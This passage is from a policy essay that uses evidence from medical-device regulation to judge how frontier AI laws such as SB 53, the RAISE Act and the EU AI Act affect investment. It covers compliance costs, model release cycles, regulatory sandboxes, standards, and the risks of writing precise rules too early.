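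Causation may also run the other way, with states passing laws on frontier models because they have frontier developers. *AI Laws and AI Adoption*, by Nonnecke (2025) of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared the number of AI laws in each state with Google searches for ChatGPT and two other chatbots, and suggested that laws may help drive adoption. But states where more people use AI probably also pass more laws about it, and searches for chatbots are a poor measure of investment in them.

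Europe's 5% is equally weak evidence of harm. Europe trailed before the AI Act existed, and its venture capital markets are smaller and more divided. Britain has no equivalent of the Act, yet it attracted only about a twenty-fourth as much investment as America in 2024. An American developer that sells in the EU also has to meet European duties wherever it trains its models, so the location of data centres is little evidence of whether companies are avoiding the rules. A better test would be whether developers release their newest models later in Europe than elsewhere now that the Commission can fine them, but it has had that power for only four months.

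## 2026: Applying the device evidence to rules for frontier models

Most device research measures the effects of making firms wait for permission, so it provides little evidence about the frontier laws now in force, which mainly require disclosure. If any device category resembles SB 53, it is class I, whose makers mostly just register their factories.

Some people want rules for frontier models to be closer to premarket approval (PMA). On 4 December 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, published the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill that would require independent safety testing before a company uses or deploys the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones. The Senate draft that Stan described would let the government block unsafe models. The device record is useful mainly as a guide to what such rules would do, and how good a guide it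 is depends on how similar the two industries are.

### What compliance costs

In Makower's survey, young companies spent about 80% of the cost of a high-risk device ($75 million of $94 million) on the stages that depended on the FDA. Estimates of compliance costs for frontier models are around 1% or lower. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put compliance with the strictest draft of the European rules at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules at the time, and the draft differed from the final Act.

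Rinehart (2025), a critic of regulation, also arrived at a small figure. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart used several language models to estimate the work that the RAISE Act, as first drafted, would require. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $300 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to $843,000. The heavier duties now apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*), so the cost would be at most 0.17% of revenue. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), so $843,000 would cover about eleven minutes of that spending.

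Rinehart reasonably took the wide range of answers as a sign that the law's cost was unpredictable, but the amounts are too small to hold back a billion-dollar project. A better objection is that an estimate of hours leaves out most of what a strict rule might demand, such as extra safeguards, computing for tests, or a later release. The EU's code gives no cost figure and states only that dealing with the largest risks "merits significant investment of time and resources", according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*.

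Compliance is a larger burden for smaller products. Germany's statistical office estimated that an ordinary high-risk system would cost about $600,000 to bring into compliance and $100,000 a year after that. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the AI Act could add as much as 17% to development costs. In this respect, a company that makes CV-sorting software is more like a device maker than OpenAI is.

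### How many firms, and how long a model sells

The FDA's list of AI devices alone has 559 manufacturers, while a federal draft of June 2026 would have ordered audits of four developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). With so few frontier developers, nobody will be able to repeat Rogers's study, which compared device types under different rules. The largest effect in that study was the entry of small new firms, which the frontier laws' revenue thresholds largely exempt.

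Models also have far shorter lives than devices. Segreto's newsletter piece *The Release Clock* counts the main releases of seven labs and finds that the average gap between one release and the next, across all the labs, fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 days in the first half of 2026. The 23 releases in that half-year work out at about one every eight weeks for each lab. Another newsletter piece, prosperinai's *AI Releases Are Accelerating...Even More?*, lists three versions of Anthropic's Opus model between February and May 2026. Models also lose the lead quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch AI's index of model ability has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the typical leader kept it for about seven weeks.

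A model keeps selling after it loses its lead, but perhaps not for much longer. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates the finances of OpenAI's GPT-5, the company's main model for four months in 2025. In that time OpenAI took in about $6 billion and had about $2 billion left after paying for the computing that served its customers. It had spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) in the four months before the launch.

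A delay that a device maker can withstand would therefore ruin a model commercially. The table shows how much of a product's sales period a review would use up. It assumes steady sales that end on a fixed date, when a patent expires or a better model appears.

| Length of review | Device that sells for 12 years | Model that sells for 12 months | Model that sells for 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.7% | 8% | 25% |
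| 7.2 months, Stern's delay for the first device of its kind | 5% | 60% | All |
| 19 months, a typical European device certificate | 13% | All | All |

When future sales are discounted at 10% a year, the device maker loses more from a 7.2-month delay, about 8% of the value of its sales, but that is still bearable. A model that earns most of its revenue in a year would lose about a twelfth of that revenue to a one-month review and nearly all of it to a 19-month review, because only a few late customers would remain. Developers would sell the model elsewhere or not build it rather than submit it to a review that long.

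The table exaggerates the cost of short reviews for two reasons. First, OpenAI's $6 billion came from its whole range, including older models, and most subscribers would have kept paying during a month's wait. Second, the table's fixed end date for sales is right only if the firm's rivals don't have to wait. If every lab's model spends a month in review, the next generation also arrives a month later, and each model keeps its full time on the market. The whole series is then postponed once, which loses less than 1% at the same discount rate.

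Much therefore depends on which developers the rule doesn't cover. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites assessments that put the leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models in mid-2026. A one-month American review would preserve most of that lead, while a seven-month review could eliminate it.

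### Investing during a race

In the opening example, building at once had an expected gain of 10, while waiting a year to learn what the rule would cost was worth 13.6. If there is a chance p that a rival takes the whole market during that year, waiting is worth 13.6 × (1 − p), which is less than 10 once p is above about 27%. A lab whose model leads for seven weeks would almost certainly lose more than a quarter of a project's value by waiting a year, so it builds now.

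The next table keeps the low compliance cost at 10 and varies the high one.

| High compliance cost | Value of building now | Firm that can safely wait | Firm that would lose the market by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | Builds now | Builds now |
| 50 | 10 | Waits | Builds now |
| 60 | 5 | Waits | Builds now |
| 80 | −5 | Waits | Never builds |

A firm that can wait will do so once the high cost passes about 43. A company that sells hiring software, for example, may lose few customers by waiting a year, and its investors can put their money elsewhere in the meantime. A firm in a race keeps building until the high cost reaches 70, so leading labs may invest through uncertainty that stops smaller companies. There was a similar split under the GDPR, when funding for young firms fell sharply and profits at established ones fell much less.

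In the last row, the bad outcome is severe enough that a firm in a race gives up the project, while a firm that can wait still builds if the news is good. For a large lab, such an outcome would be losing the right to sell a finished model, which is a reasonable fear given the export controls on Fable.

Competition between developers also affects safety spending. *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, a Transformer article by the New York law's author, argues that a company that tests for six months loses customers to one that tests for three, and so tests less next time. A strict rule that binds both would let each test for longer without falling behind. This is a good argument for requiring a minimum amount of testing, but a weaker one for the law New York enacted, which lets developers choose how long they test and mostly requires them to disclose it.

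### Who bears the harm

Doctors choosing a stent care about the patient a faulty one would harm, which is why European doctors used more of a product once they could read its American trial. Frontier laws target a different harm, which Fisher Phillips' *New York Poised to Enact First-of-Its-Kind AI Safety Law* describes as mass casualties and billion-dollar damage. Most of the victims would never have bought the model. A bank choosing a model to summarise contracts won't pay more for one that refuses to help a stranger design a virus.

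Strict testing for such risks is therefore unlikely to pay for itself through higher sales, as it could for stents. For the same reason, firms will do too little of it unless a law makes them. This strengthens the case for a strict rule, but makes it less likely that the rule attracts investment. Some risks also matter to buyers, such as an AI agent leaking a business's files or exceeding its instructions, and a trusted test for those might well increase sales.

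Regulators also know much less about how models fail. In Rogers's data, moving a device to lighter rules tended to go well only after decades of use had revealed its common faults, and chatbots have been in wide use for about four years. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, call the assessment of AI risks immature and argue that the Act should serve first as a way of learning what works. The device evidence suggests that this immaturity is a reason not to rely on experience alone to reveal dangers, but also that an approval standard written today would be unclear. Each new model may do things that no earlier one could, so every application for approval might be like one for the first device of its kind.

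### Selling in a market without moving there

American device companies that sold first in Germany usually kept their engineers in the United States. Frontier developers can build in one place and sell in another even more easily, because they deliver their product over the internet. European duties apply to models offered in Europe, wherever they were built. New York's bill, as the legislature passed it, also applied to models built elsewhere. It covered models that a company developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*.

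The AI Alliance, an industry group, warned that companies might have to move research out of New York to avoid the burden. Under the rule's wording, a company that moved its laboratory to New Jersey would have escaped the rule only if it also stopped serving New Yorkers. Companies are more likely to respond to a costly rule by releasing a model late in one market or leaving out some features, as Meta and Apple did in Europe. That harms users in that market without moving many jobs. After the MDR, European firms also moved first launches far more often than they moved research.

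### Ways to make a strict rule clearer

A government can make a rule more predictable without making it less strict. The device evidence offers several ways to do this, and each would work somewhat differently for frontier models.

Published guidance is the cheapest option. Stern's most cautious estimate was that written criteria shortened device reviews by 41%. For frontier models, the closest equivalent is the safety chapter of the EU's code. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, judged the heaviest requirements in an earlier draft mostly feasible for big companies (*Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Guidance is no less clear for being voluntary. As Prabhakar and colleagues point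 out, it can explain a practice in more detail than a statute does, though there is no penalty for ignoring it.

Deadlines for the regulator would matter more for models than they did for devices, because a month's delay takes up much more of a model's useful life. They should be easier to meet in one respect, because there are fewer products to review. European notified bodies had to recertify products that makers had built up over decades, while Segreto's seven labs produced 23 releases in six months. At that rate, a regulator would have about four reviews under way at a time if each took a month, but more than 70 if each took 19 months, and most of those models would be obsolete. The main difficulty would be hiring people who can judge the models, since the same labs want to employ them.

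A deadline also needs a rule for what happens when the regulator misses it. Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object by a deadline, which the agency could extend to 180 days at most. Under the EU's new time limits for devices, the maker does not automatically get a certificate if a limit is missed. Automatic permission is hard to defend for a model that might help someone kill thousands of people, so the developer would still risk an open-ended wait.

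A safe harbour treats a firm as having met its legal duty if it takes specified steps. The EU's code is not a full safe harbour, because following it creates no legal presumption that the developer has complied, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A full safe harbour would be clearer, but it might weaken safety if the specified steps were inadequate. Rogers's evidence supports this concern, because it suggests that devices became safer after their makers lost a legal defence against injury claims. A middle course would protect developers from fines while leaving injured people free to sue.

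### Standards in uncertain markets

Recognised technical standards can make a vague duty concrete, and there is some evidence for preferring them to regulation in a new industry. *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets* (Blind, Petersen and Riillo, 2017) used a survey of German companies to compare how formal standards and regulation affect innovation efficiency, roughly how much innovation a firm gets for what it spends. In highly uncertain markets, regulation was associated with lower efficiency and standards with higher efficiency. The pattern reversed in settled markets.

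Frontier AI is among the least settled markets, so the finding by Blind and colleagues favours standards over detailed statutes. But they measured uncertainty about the market rather than about the law, and most of the firms in such a survey make ordinary products. European AI standards are also hard to classify as either standards or regulation, because they are voluntary documents that a regulation gives legal force.

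Other research is less encouraging. The Innovation Research Caucus' evidence review, *Standards and Innovation* (2025), found that standards reduce uncertainty and help incremental improvement but may restrict radical innovation in volatile markets. One way this happens, which Foucart and Li discuss in *Role of Technology Standards in Product Innovation*, is that a standard can keep an old technology in use too long by discouraging investment in its successor. These findings are consistent with those of Blind and colleagues if standards help firms get more from the technology they have but make it harder to switch to a new one. An AI safety standard for reporting incidents seems unlikely to lock firms into one technology, but a standard that prescribes a particular model design could.

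Standards work is slow and technical, and Lewis and colleagues note that large multinational companies supply most of the participants because small firms and charities can't spare the staff. Standards bodies have also traditionally charged for their documents, and a rule isn't clear in practice to a start-up that has to pay to find out what the law expects. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest in free access to harmonised standards comes first, and the international bodies have challenged the consequences in court.

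### Sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tries out a product on a limited number of customers while the regulator supervises. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set up the first one, for financial technology, in 2015. It accepted 118 of the 375 firms that applied by mid-2019. Each accepted firm got a case officer who helped design the test and explained the rules, and after six months the firm could seek permanent authorisation.

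*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compared firms that had entered a regulatory sandbox with firms that would enter later. Over the next two years, the firms already in a sandbox raised 15% more capital, or about $700,000 more per firm, and were 50% more likely to raise any. Sandbox firms were also more likely to survive than similar firms that never entered (75% against 60%).

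The details suggest that clarity was part of the reason. Small and young firms gained most, and the additional money came especially from foreign investors and investors new to the firm. The most distant investors had likewise pulled back furthest after the GDPR. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed less explanation of the rules.

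However, the regulator chose firms that it thought had a genuine innovation, so investors may have read acceptance as a seal of quality. Some firms may also have put off raising money until they got in. Comparing them with later entrants addresses much of the selection problem, since the regulator eventually picked those firms too, but Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge that entry was not random. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) found evidence of a wider benefit. After one start-up entered the sandbox, other start-ups in its industry raised more money and more new ones appeared. The follower firms in Stern's study also seemed to learn from another firm's finished review.

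The AI Act, as adopted, required every member state to have an AI sandbox by August 2026. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, doubts that the sandboxes will attract many firms. The authorities can't relax the Act's requirements inside the sandbox, a firm that completes the programme gets no presumption of conformity, and firms worry about revealing secrets. National authorities differ in staff and approach, so firms might shop around for the friendliest one. Sandboxes are also expensive to run and directly help only the firms they admit.

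Keeping the requirements in force is not a flaw if the aim is to make the rules clearer without making them more lenient. The lack of a presumption of compliance is a bigger problem, because a firm could follow a regulator's advice for months and still not know whether its product complies. Sandboxes also suit companies that build on frontier models better than they suit the models' developers, who may replace a model before a test ends. The British test lasted six months, longer than GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model.

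### The case against precise early rules

Clear rules are usually specific, and specific rules can go out of date. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, lawmakers may need to update thresholds based on computing power very often because developers keep finding ways to train with less computing. The amount of computing also predicts risk poorly, since it doesn't reflect how people distribute and use a model. The report advised against relying on it alone.

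Precision also helps firms that want to avoid a rule. A developer that knows the threshold is 10²⁶ operations can stop just below it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* describes how firms might follow the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. High compliance costs give them a reason to avoid its requirements, and heavy fines encourage them to do so in ways that look lawful. Lawmakers can add a general duty to catch what the specific test misses, but this makes the rule vague again. Rinehart complained that New York's first draft required developers to pass an audit and then meet a separate standard of reasonable risk. He asked what the second standard was for if the audit was thorough. One answer is that it makes gaming the audit less worthwhile.

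Nobody can yet turn some proposals into precise rules. Ben Lorica, a data scientist who is cautious about new regulation, examined calls to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces their successors. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asked whether using a coding agent to improve a training program would count as recursive self-improvement. He thought it more practical to require tests of internal models before labs use them to build new ones, but asked who would set the criteria.

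The most serious objection to early rules is that they may lock in the wrong tests. The FDA did not publish criteria for drug-eluting stents until six years after the first application, but new AI models come out so often that regulators could gather experience much faster. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents SB 53 as a way to build evidence for later rules without freezing the technology. But each developer chooses its own danger thresholds, so the results may be hard to compare.

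Even if results were comparable, nobody could count how many engineered pandemics a safety test prevented, the way a stent trial can count how many patients have heart attacks. A regulator could therefore use a poor test for years without finding out. That uncertainty is a strong reason to keep particular tests out of statutes. It is a much weaker reason to leave out who decides, what a developer must file and how long the regulator may take, since none of these depends on knowing which tests work.

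Regulators would then have to revise the tests regularly, and promised revisions can make firms wait, as European device makers seem to have done. Leading AI labs can't wait like that, so frequent updates should reduce investment at the frontier less than they did in devices. Makers of CV-sorting software can wait, and for them a standard that changes every year could do more harm than a slightly outdated one.
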